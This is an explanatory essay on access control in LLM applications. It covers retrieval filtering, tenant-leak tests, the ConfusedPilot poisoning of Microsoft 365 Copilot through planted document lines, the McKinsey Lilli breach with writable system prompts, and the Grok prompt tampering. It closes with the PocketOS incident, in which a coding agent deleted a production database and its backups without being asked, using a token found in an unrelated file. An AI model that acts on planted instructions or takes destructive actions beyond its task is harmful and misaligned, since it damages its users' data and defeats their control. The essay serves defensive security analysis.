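The developer can fetch more candidates before filtering, and four would be enough for Ana, but this works badly in a large collection. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, then measured the share of relevant, permitted passages that reached the final five. It was 100% with 100 passages in the index, 10% with 1,000, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. No forbidden passage got through, but an assistant that misses nearly everything is useless, and its developer will be tempted to loosen the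 filter. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that avoid this loss by applying the filter during the search.

Databases that search all the data and remove forbidden results afterwards can also reveal hidden records. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) reconstructed such records from widely used databases that work this way, including PostgreSQL with row-level security.

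Asking the model to withhold text the user should not see is the weakest method, because that text is already in its input. Tests can also overstate how well it works. *MemArena* (2026) measures whether assistants that store one person's memories keep protected facts from people who should not have them. The prompt contains no rules about individual facts. When the assistants did not reveal a protected fact, it was because they didn't have it, not because they applied a permission. With one keyword-based search system, the conversation containing the protected fact fell outside the top ten results for 76.7% of 73 questions. Improving the search would probably make such an assistant leak more.

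Inspecting the answer before the user sees it doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that stops a model from repeating a source's wording. It reduced copying of 20-token stretches to zero (a token is a word or part of one). But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them along the way, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running the model Qwen3-8B.

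Filtering before retrieval is the best of these choices, but the developer still has to decide whose permissions to use. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to draft an email to Ana about Leeds. A filter based only on Ben's permissions would allow the closure plan into the draft. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval has to respect the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange. Here the assistant could retrieve only the documents in $A_{\text{Ben}} \cap A_{\text{Ana}}$, which are the lease notice and the travel policy. This rule is strict, since Ben may have good reason to tell Ana about the closure, but he can still add that to the email himself.

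### Measuring leaks between customers

When one service holds several customers' documents, a missing filter can expose one company's files to another. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested for this on OGX, the open-source software in which they had implemented their own filter. They created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They then sent 300 questions from one tenant's users about another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injections, some of which impersonated someone with a different role.

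Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the 300 questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage. The injections retrieved another tenant's data in 72 of 90 attempts when the customer's program managed the search, and in 56 of 90 when the server did. With the filter, both kinds of attempt failed every time. These figures count what the search returned, whether or not the model repeated it.

The near-total leakage is unsurprising, because the questions were about other tenants' documents and nothing blocked access. It doesn't show how many commercial services lack a filter. The zero leakage with filtering also follows from the design, if the sign-in system identifies the tenant correctly and every document has the right owner recorded. The more informative result is that filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took up to several seconds to reply.

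Filtering also worked in the customer's program, but a customer who controls that program can skip the filter. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole loop on the server, which added about three seconds to each answer in their tests.

A filter can exist and still have a bug. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated one with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. When application code did the filtering, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked. When the database did it, none leaked. Because they simulated the bug, the 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real applications leak, but it does show how a bug like this could escape notice. If each query independently had that chance of leaking, the probability that 100 test queries would all come back clean is

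$$0.998^{100} \approx 0.82.$$

A service with 10,000 queries a day would meanwhile leak about 20 times a day.

Budigi and Sirigiri conclude that nobody can forget a filter that the database enforces. This is true when the rule is stored in the database, but their sample query sets the tenant filter in the query text, so a developer could leave it out of the next query.

### ConfusedPilot

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early attacks on a commercial document assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employees use to search and summarize their company's documents. The researchers filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from a public set of questions and answers. They then attacked Copilot as an ordinary employee might, by saving and sharing files, without breaking into any account or altering the victim's prompts.

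The confidentiality failure occurred because Copilot answered from an index that it updated only periodically, so it could still use a document that its owner had just deleted. After the researchers deleted a genuine document, its contents kept appearing in answers for about 164 seconds. When they removed the sensitive text but kept the file, the text remained available for about 183 seconds.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how this delay could expose a secret. An owner shares a confidential file with the wrong colleague and withdraws access before the colleague opens it. The colleague can no longer open the file in SharePoint but may still get its contents from Copilot. This is plausible, but the published timings are for deletions, not withdrawn permissions. A three-minute window is also short, although it would be longer in a system that updates its index nightly.

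The integrity failure let one user's document corrupt the answers Copilot gave to others. In the researchers' example, a sales manager writes a report showing that jacket sales are up, and a saleswoman shares a false report that they are down. At first, Copilot presents both reports to the sales director, with links. After the saleswoman adds a line stating that her document trumps all others, Copilot gives the director only the false figures. When she adds another line forbidding citation "for privacy reasons", the link disappears, and the director can no longer see who wrote the report.

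Another added line, which declared the contents confidential, caused a loss of availability by making Copilot refuse to discuss jacket sales, even from the genuine report. The false-figures attack took between 74 seconds and almost seven minutes to work, depending on how many documents Copilot had to index. The published results include these delays but no success rates.

No permission check would have stopped the saleswoman in the Leeds example. She was allowed to create and share a file, the director was allowed to read it, and nobody changed the manager's report, so by the strict definition the stored data kept its integrity. But permission to save a file in a shared folder also let her influence what colleagues read about any topic. A company can reduce this influence by having the assistant take sales figures only from a folder that the finance department controls. If the director saves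 Copilot's answer in a new document, the index picks that up too, and deleting the original file no longer removes the false figures.

Microsoft has since added controls over what Copilot uses as a source. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting that excludes external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default and would not exclude a report by an employee. Researchers have continued to find flaws in Copilot. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes one that exposed company files and login codes.

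### When the permissions were wrong to begin with

Suppose someone in personnel saves the Leeds closure plan on a site that the whole company can open. Ana asks about Leeds, and the assistant summarizes the plan for her. An assistant with no filter would give her the same answer, but here the filter has worked correctly, because Ana now has permission to open the file.

The two failures have different causes. If $I_u$ is the set of documents that the company intends user $u$ to read, an assistant with a missing or stale filter returns documents outside $A_u$. An assistant with a perfect filter can still return anything in

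$$A_u \setminus I_u,$$

the documents that the user may open but was never meant to. An administrator can usually tell which has happened by having the employee open the file directly in SharePoint. If it opens, the company has to correct the file's permissions, and a better filter won't help.

Microsoft calls the second problem oversharing and describes it as one of the most common risks organizations encounter when they deploy Copilot. It explains that Copilot surfaces information users already have permission to access. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual sources as sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Before Copilot, an employee might have had to search for many hours to find a forgotten restructuring plan, and few people bothered. Now, asking the assistant about next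 quarter's goals can bring up that plan.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, its customers' permissions were unmanaged and much of their security depended on obscurity. He adds that administrators now have a range of tools for managing permissions.

The available evidence does not show how often oversharing causes harm. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but he gave no count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* reports on a July 2026 survey in which two thirds of organizations had delayed or canceled Copilot over fears of exposing confidential data. The survey did not measure leaks, and CoreView,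 which ran it, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365.

Microsoft suggests starting with a pilot that gives a small group of users access to up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. This gives administrators time to correct permissions elsewhere. Some instead turn on Restricted Content Discovery, which is quicker and hides a site from company-wide search and from Copilot. In *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents*, Heil (2026) describes a test of this setting on a site with two Word documents. SharePoint's search found nothing, but an agent built in Copilot Studio still found the file. The setting does not change who can open a file, and the test account had full access to both documents, so the agent bypassed no permissions.

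### The confidential emails of early 2026

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Copilot had summarized emails labeled confidential. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the fault in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from using it, but Copilot Chat still used labeled messages in users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to January 21 and the start of the fix to early February.

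Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. NHS England's IT support dashboard carried a notice about the fault. NHS England told the BBC that only their authors had been able to access the emails and that no patient data had been exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*).

The policy that failed was supposed to give the assistant less access than its user. A company may want this because a summary is easy to paste into a message to somebody else and may not carry the original's label. People are meant to be able to read emails they wrote, so the assistant did not exceed its user's permissions, and the emails were not overshared. Microsoft attributed the failure to a code issue, so it also affected administrators who had configured their policies correctly.

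Administrators could also easily miss the error. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes how one administrator learned of it from a reader's comment, after the fix had arrived. He then asked Copilot about a made-up "Project Bunny" that he had mentioned in a labeled email. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Other administrators can run the same test after each update.

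## A company chatbot whose instructions could be rewritten

The policy that failed in Copilot is part of the assistant's configuration, the settings that control an LLM application. Configuration also includes the application's instructions, tool list, credentials and sharing rules. Developers often store much of it as plain text in a file or database table, where anyone with the right permission can read or edit it.

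That permission is separate from access to the data. An employee may be unable to open a single payroll record and still be able to edit the sentence that tells the assistant how to answer questions about pay. Let $c$ be the configuration, $q$ a question and $D_q$ the data the application fetches for it. The model $M$ then produces

$$\text{answer} = M(c, q, D_q).$$

The false report about jacket sales changed $D_q$ only for questions about jackets. Someone who can edit $c$ can alter the answer to every later question without changing any documents.

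### Who should read and change each part

| Part | Who needs to read it | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The application, the model and the developers | A few named developers, after a colleague's review |
| Tool list | The application, the model and the developers | The same developers, with a security check on any new tool |
| Credentials | Only the code that runs the tool call | An administrator |
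| Policies | The code that enforces them, and auditors | The data's owner or security staff, never the model |

The application reads its instructions every time it answers a question but doesn't need to change them while it runs. The account it uses for answering can therefore lack write permission, and developers can release new instructions through a different account. Credentials need the tightest limits on read access. If a developer pastes a password into the instructions, as some makers do in Copilot Studio, the password reaches the model and possibly the user.

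Dify, an open-source platform for building LLM applications, had a flaw that let ordinary users read and change an application's orchestration, which sets out how its parts work together. NVD's *CVE-2025-43862 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that versions before 0.6.12 hid the orchestration page from these users in the web interface but did not restrict their access to it. OSV's *CVE-2025-43862* (2025) rates the flaw 7.6 out of 10, with a low impact on confidentiality and a high impact on integrity.

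### CodeWall's report on Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched its internal chatbot, Lilli, in 2023. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on March 9, 2026, Lilli served more than 43,000 employees and handled over 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

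On February 28, CodeWall sent an AI agent to look for weaknesses in Lilli, without giving it a password. The agent found 22 addresses on the platform that accepted requests from programs without requiring a sign-in. One of them had an SQL injection flaw. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database. Price told The Stack that the exercise cost $20 in model usage.

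By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files. It also found 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research, which Lilli used to answer questions, and 95 configurations across 12 types of model. The database included Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that an application sends to the model with each question. They set out how Lilli should answer and cite sources, and what it should refuse.

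CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten these prompts with one database command, without changing the software. It doesn't claim that its agent changed any. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) refers to 95 writable system prompts, which is a slightly stronger claim than CodeWall's own. CodeWall lists the 95 configurations among its findings beyond the database and doesn't say how many of them the agent could have changed.

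### What McKinsey confirmed

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours, but does not mention the system prompts or any of CodeWall's figures. CodeWall is therefore the only source for the claim that an outsider could have rewritten Lilli's instructions. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's report before publication. If so, McKinsey could have objected to any serious errors.

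The figures need more caution. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, finds the vulnerability credible but objects that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between what its agent could reach, what it read and what it copied. A database can report how many rows a table has without returning any of them, so the agent may have counted 46.5 million messages and read very few. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. It says it limited access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope.

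McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. CodeWall says the agent saw employees' identifiers and read individual employees' search histories. Both accounts could be true, since an employee's identifier isn't client data. But searches about current work might well mention a client, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether the agent saw client data.

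A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk", but CodeWall says anyone who knew where to look could get a direct download address from the database. Separate storage would not protect the passages that McKinsey had already copied from its research for Lilli to search.

CodeWall says it alerted McKinsey on March 1. By the next day, McKinsey had patched all the addresses that didn't require a sign-in, taken a development environment offline and blocked public access to the technical documentation. The Financial Times' source says the alert came at the end of February.

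### The permission behind the flaw

These repairs closed the way in, but by themselves they would not have fixed the design error, which was how much the database account could do. The vulnerable address recorded users' searches, which requires only permission to add rows to one table. If CodeWall is right, the account could also overwrite the instructions for the whole platform.

A developer could divide the work among three accounts. The names here are invented, and the commands are for PostgreSQL:

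```sql
GRANT INSERT ON search_history TO search_service;
GRANT SELECT ON instructions TO chat_service;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON instructions TO release_service;
```

If these are the accounts' only permissions on the two tables, an attacker who takes over the first account can fill the search history with nonsense but cannot read or change the instructions. The third account adds each new version of the instructions as a new row and cannot overwrite an old one, so developers can return to an earlier version.

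As with Hardy's billing file, the number of excess permissions is a poor guide to the harm. Even if all 95 configurations were writable, they would equal only about 0.0002% of the number of chat messages, but they could affect far more of Lilli's answers than any 95 messages could.

CodeWall warns that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The sceptical commentary calls this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep versions of its settings. Wharton recommends both, along with integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorized changes. In one such check, the developer computes a fingerprint of the approved text, a short value that changes if anyone alters a character. The application loads instructions $c$ only if

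$$h(c) = h^*,$$

where $h$ computes the fingerprint and $h^*$ is the approved value. The check works only if $h^*$ is stored somewhere the attacker cannot write. An attacker who can edit both the instructions and the fingerprint can simply replace the two together.

Some developers keep instructions with the program's source code, so that changes are recorded and can be reviewed. The repository must then be protected too. In July 2025, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) disclosed that the build settings for Amazon's coding assistant contained an "inappropriately scoped" token for the code-hosting site GitHub, which exposed the assistant's code to changes by outsiders.

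### A rewritten prompt at xAI

In May 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI made the kind of change to its chatbot, Grok, that CodeWall said somebody could have made to Lilli. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said the unauthorized change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies on X, even when people had asked about something else.

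xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", the company said in a post that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. A review requirement is weak if an employee can still write to the live prompt without completing the review. The account that publishes the prompt should refuse any version that lacks an approval.

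The change was easy to notice because the replies were far off topic. If someone had edited Lilli's instructions to make it play down one kind of financial risk, consultants would have received fluent, on-topic answers from a tool their own firm had built. At 500,000 prompts a month, a change to the main assistant that went unnoticed for a week could have affected more than 100,000 answers.

WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions* lists xAI's remedies: a check before employees can alter prompts, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Limiting who can change the prompts while letting everyone read them is sensible for a public chatbot. Outsiders can look for suspicious edits in the published text, although they have to trust that Grok is running the same version.

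### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Users can often work out the prompt's rules without seeing them, by making requests and noting which ones the application refuses.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, a customer who learns the figure gains almost nothing. If only the prompt enforces it, the leak makes it easier to get the model to allow a larger payment, but the bank's real mistake, as with the medical assistant, was relying on the model to enforce the limit.

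A leaked password or key is dangerous in itself, so developers should keep both out of the prompt altogether.

In August 2026, OWASP renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure, widened it, and moved it from seventh place to eighth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the system prompt is only one part of what an application sends to the model out of the user's sight. The rest includes tool descriptions, policy text that the application retrieves, and other developer instructions. A developer who removed every secret from the system prompt but left a key in a tool description would have fixed the problem named in the 2025 title, but the model could still reveal the key.

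OWASP now treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives an example in which an attacker extracts only the names of an agent's tools and the values they take. The attacker then knows what to ask for in the next prompt injection, even though the leak reveals no password and breaks no rule. In another example, the instructions send users with the tier code "GOLD_42A" to a premium agent, and an attacker who learns the code poses as a premium customer. This works only if the application accepts the code from the conversation instead of looking up the customer's tier in the account.

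Developers can't hide a tool's name and inputs from the model, because it needs them to call the tool. SecureFlag recommends giving the model only the tools and inputs each task needs, and leaving out notes about which roles may use them.

Both of OWASP's titles describe unauthorized reading, so they are a poor guide to Lilli's more serious problem, which was that its instructions could be rewritten. A company could follow all this advice and publish a prompt with no secrets in it, yet still let a stranger change that prompt.

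### The objection that this is ordinary web security

Several people who examined the Lilli case said that it wasn't really about AI. Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the causes were classic failures of application security. The sceptical commentary makes the same point and calls "AI platform hack" effective marketing. They are right about the entry point, which involved a missing sign-in and an SQL injection flaw. Web developers already knew how to prevent both in 2005.

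Rai seems to go too far in adding that established security frameworks have no category for silently changing how a chatbot responds to a whole company. Saltzer and Schroeder's category of unauthorized modification covers it, and the people who scored the Dify flaw recorded a high impact on integrity in the usual way. Standards bodies had also begun to address prompts before the Lilli case. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organization ETSI, includes the principle "Document data, models and prompts".

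Programs kept their rules in databases before LLMs. An online shop may store its discounts in one, and an attacker who can write to that table can cut every price to a dollar. But the shop's code uses a discount only to calculate a price. A sentence in an LLM application's instructions can affect anything the model writes and any tool call it makes, so one edit can distort financial advice, remove citations and change which records an agent fetches.

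Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't help much when someone can rewrite the chatbot's instructions. A model is trained to disregard commands in emails and web pages, but altered instructions arrive through the operator's own channel, which the model is supposed to follow. It might refuse something blatantly harmful, but an instruction to recommend one supplier a little more often looks like ordinary business.

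CodeWall warns that an attacker could rewrite the prompts to make Lilli ignore access controls, but this would work only for controls that Lilli leaves to the model. Where the database enforces them, altered instructions can still misuse whatever each user is allowed to see. Let $U$ be the people who use the application before anyone notices the change. Even if every tool runs with user credentials, the attacker's instructions can draw on

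$$\bigcup_{u \in U} P_u,$$

as far as the tools allow, because each user in turn supplies their own permissions. A hostile document affects only people whose questions retrieve it, while altered instructions affect everyone in $U$. To obtain the data, the attacker would still need a way out, such as a tool that sends email. CodeWall suggests a slower one, in which Lilli works confidential details into its answers and a consultant pastes them into a document for a client.

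Recovery is harder too. A shop that restores its discount table can then find the orders that went through at the wrong price. A company can restore a prompt just as quickly, but employees may already have used the chatbot's advice in presentations and decisions. Wharton suggests that companies ask after an incident whether anyone altered the model's behavior and whether its earlier answers need rechecking. McKinsey could tell which answers to recheck only if it knew which version of the instructions had produced each one, so an application should log the version with every reply.

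## A coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's database. No attacker was involved, whereas CodeWall had sent its agent to attack Lilli. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data at the cloud host Railway on a volume, which is storage that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

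### One request on a Friday afternoon

The company's founder published his account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. For that it needed an access token. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task and sent a single command to Railway's application programming interface (API), which lets programs control Railway:

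```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Railway deleted the database along with the volume's backups, and Crane says this took nine seconds. The newest copy he could still restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

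It isn't clear how a deletion meant for staging reached production. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment. Staging and production may therefore have had instances of the same volume, and deleting it may have removed both. Alternatively, the agent may have used the wrong volume's number.

### Where the reports conflict

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was optimizing infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources", which would make the deletion a mistaken attempt to follow an order. Business Today gives no source for this command, and neither Crane nor Railway mentions it. The two companies had reason to blame each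 other, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the unsourced detail.

Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Techzine says that data from recent months could not be fully recovered, and an AI-generated entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, but he posted again on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), published by ABC News, reports that Crane then said Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. The three months of bookings were therefore recovered, and the lasting damage was the outage and the manual work.

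Railway recovered the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" in Railway's web dashboard. Crane could not restore those backups himself. He believed the deletion had destroyed them, but it may only have hidden them.

### A token for managing domains

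Several choices by PocketOS and Railway made the deletion possible. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and he calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything.

That goes too far, because Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy that predates the incident, already lists project tokens that work in only one environment. But none of Railway's tokens was limited to particular operations, so Abdelwahab is too generous to Railway in saying that the right scope existed and that the token page didn't make it obvious which one to choose. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so the narrowest token for Crane's job would have been one for the production environment.

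| Token | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|
| Whole account (the one the agent found) | Yes |
| One workspace | Yes, if it was PocketOS's workspace |
| Production environment only | Probably |
| Staging environment only | Probably not, unless the environments shared the volume |
| Adding and removing domains only | No, but Railway did not offer one |

If the token had only allowed changes to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request and PocketOS would have lost nothing. Checking the user's permissions would not have helped, since a founder is presumably entitled to delete his own company's volumes. As in the Supabase demonstration, the agent may have had no permissions that the user lacked ($P_a \setminus P_u$ may have been empty), but the permissions it had beyond what the task needed, $P_a \setminus P_t$, covered the whole production system.

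### A secret within reach

Nobody had given this token to the agent. It was on a developer's machine, in a file the agent could read, so a list of the tools and credentials that PocketOS meant the agent to have would have missed it. If $P_0$ is the set of permissions the developer deliberately granted, $K$ the set of credentials the agent can find, and $P_k$ what credential $k$ allows, the agent's real permissions are

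$$P_a = P_0 \cup \bigcup_{k \in K} P_k.$$

If Crane had stored the token elsewhere, the agent could not have made the request unless it found another powerful credential. Keeping $K$ small is harder than it sounds. In a Hacker News discussion of the incident, one developer described letting a coding agent read only selected folders and asking it to find its own API key. The agent found the key within a couple of minutes, in a folder it seemed to need in order to run. This is one person's anecdote, but other developers can easily repeat the test.

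Developers can connect an agent to Railway's MCP server without leaving a token on the disk. The developer signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. The tokens expire quickly, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools.

### Confirmation and delay

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The API deleted volumes immediately, without asking for confirmation.

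Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or an email to a person. If the API had required one, the volume would probably have survived, because a person would have had to approve a deletion that nobody wanted. A simple "are you sure?" sent back to the agent would have been much weaker because, as several people in the Hacker News discussion pointed out, the agent could just answer yes. Another commenter had built APIs that first return a list of what a request would delete and a single-use code to confirm it. That might have been more effective here than a simple prompt if the list had included the word "production".

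Requiring a person's approval would interrupt the scripts that companies run all day, with nobody watching, to create and remove test systems through the API. A delay before deletion would let those scripts keep running. If the API had given Crane the dashboard's 48 hours to undo a deletion, the agent would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, since he had noticed it and contacted Railway within ten minutes.

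### Backups that one request could delete

If PocketOS had stored a daily backup separately, where the token could not delete it, the company would have lost at most about a day of bookings when the agent deleted the live database. Instead, it had to fall back on a copy from three months earlier.

Deleting a backup should require a separate permission that an agent working on the database does not have, so that one request cannot delete both copies, even if they are on different hardware. Railway's disaster backups met this condition because customers' tokens could not delete them. But Crane had to depend on Railway's staff to restore them because he could not do it himself.

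A Railway customer had already raised this risk in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny). The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about accidentally wiping the production volume and losing its backups too. Another user suggested making copies offsite. Crane says the warning was buried in Railway's documentation. But a company whose customers can't operate without its data should test whether it can restore that data, and a test would have revealed the problem.

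### Rules the agent could ignore

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, and Crane says it broke every one of them. The text he quotes contains two rules. One forbids guessing, and the other forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks changes to source code, and the agent did not use it to delete the volume. Notebookcheck leaves out the word "git" when it quotes the second rule, which makes the rule appear to cover the deletion.

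A better rule might have stopped the agent, though nobody can say how reliably, and an enforced limit would have been more dependable. Cursor can ask the user before it runs a command, and a developer who saw `volumeDelete` in a request during a staging task might well have refused. But in *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone who appears to be on staff explains that the agent runs commands without asking when the Auto-Run setting is on. The editor's protection for files outside the project doesn't cover terminal commands.

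Crane later posted that the agent had been in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. If so, a limit he thought the software enforced had failed. Users had reported this kind of bug, and a reply in *I can't believe this bug is back again* confirms that Cursor was tracking cases in which the editor left plan mode by itself. That makes Crane's version plausible but doesn't establish what happened at PocketOS.

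### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this reply as a confession and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing".

The model generated the reply after the deletion, in answer to an accusing question. It could draw on whatever the conversation still contained, including its instructions and the command it had sent, so parts of the reply may well be accurate. But the reply is much weaker evidence of why the model chose the deletion. A model can write "I guessed" because a guess caused the error or because that is a likely thing to write after an error, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone. The claim to have broken every principle is also doubtful, since the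 git rule didn't apply.

Agents produce this kind of apology fairly readily. In *Agent Ran Database Command in Ask Mode*, a Cursor user complains that an agent changed a database in a mode meant to be read-only. When the user objected, the agent replied with a similar list of its mistakes and what it should have done instead.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. Some security executives were less careful. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the agent's explanation "revealing" and uses it to argue that this was an access control failure. His conclusion is reasonable, but the token's permissions are enough to support it without the agent's apology.

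An investigator would do better to start with Railway's request log and Cursor's record of the commands the agent ran than with the agent's apology. Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would also be more useful than the apology, though it wouldn't prove the cause. Crane published the command and the apology but not the steps between the credential mismatch and the deletion. An investigator can still use the apology to find things to check, such as whether staging and production shared a volume.

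### Railway's repair and its limits

Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026) that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted in the dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of their backups. Such a delay would be of little use if an agent's token could cancel it, because the agent could then delete the data permanently.

The delay covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping one, which erases the contents and leaves the volume in place. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a production volume on May 7 received a reply explaining this distinction. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

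An agent that has the database password can also empty every table without touching the volume. To recover from this, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends point-in-time recovery, which keeps a continuous record of changes so that a developer can restore the database to the minute before the mistake. The guide also tells customers to keep their own copies offsite, and says that only these copies survive the deletion of a volume or project. Neither measure protects confidentiality, because an agent may have read data or sent it elsewhere, and restoring the database doesn't reverse that.

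Railway has done less about the tokens. Its *Public API* still lists tokens for an account, a workspace or an environment, and none is limited to reading or to managing domains. In the summer of 2026, a customer who feared that an agent might delete production data asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer in dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that Railway has none. It suggested the MCP server and written instructions for the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is close to what PocketOS had relied on.

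### Blaming the agent or the permissions

The agent can be blamed for the deletion because nobody asked it to delete anything, and it used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called it a "rogue customer AI" in his statement to ABC News, although he also mentioned the all-powerful token and the missing delay. OWASP would call the problem excessive autonomy.

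People also make this mistake. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes sent the same `volumeDelete` command and deleted the volume that held the production data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), which describes the incident, doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention the disaster backups that were later used to recover PocketOS's data.

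A better model also may not prevent such failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in the TicketOracle tests that same month, yet at PocketOS it deleted a whole database with no attacker present. Evidently, developers can't count on a model that resists hostile instructions to also use good judgment about a credential mismatch.

Mondaq argues that the real problem was a series of failures in permissions and governance, not the agent, but I would not excuse the agent entirely.

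A more careful model would have stopped and asked about the mismatch, and model developers should work on that. But better judgment only makes such requests less frequent. The token and the missing delay determined what this request could destroy, and PocketOS and Railway could have fixed both before the agent started work, without predicting what it would do.

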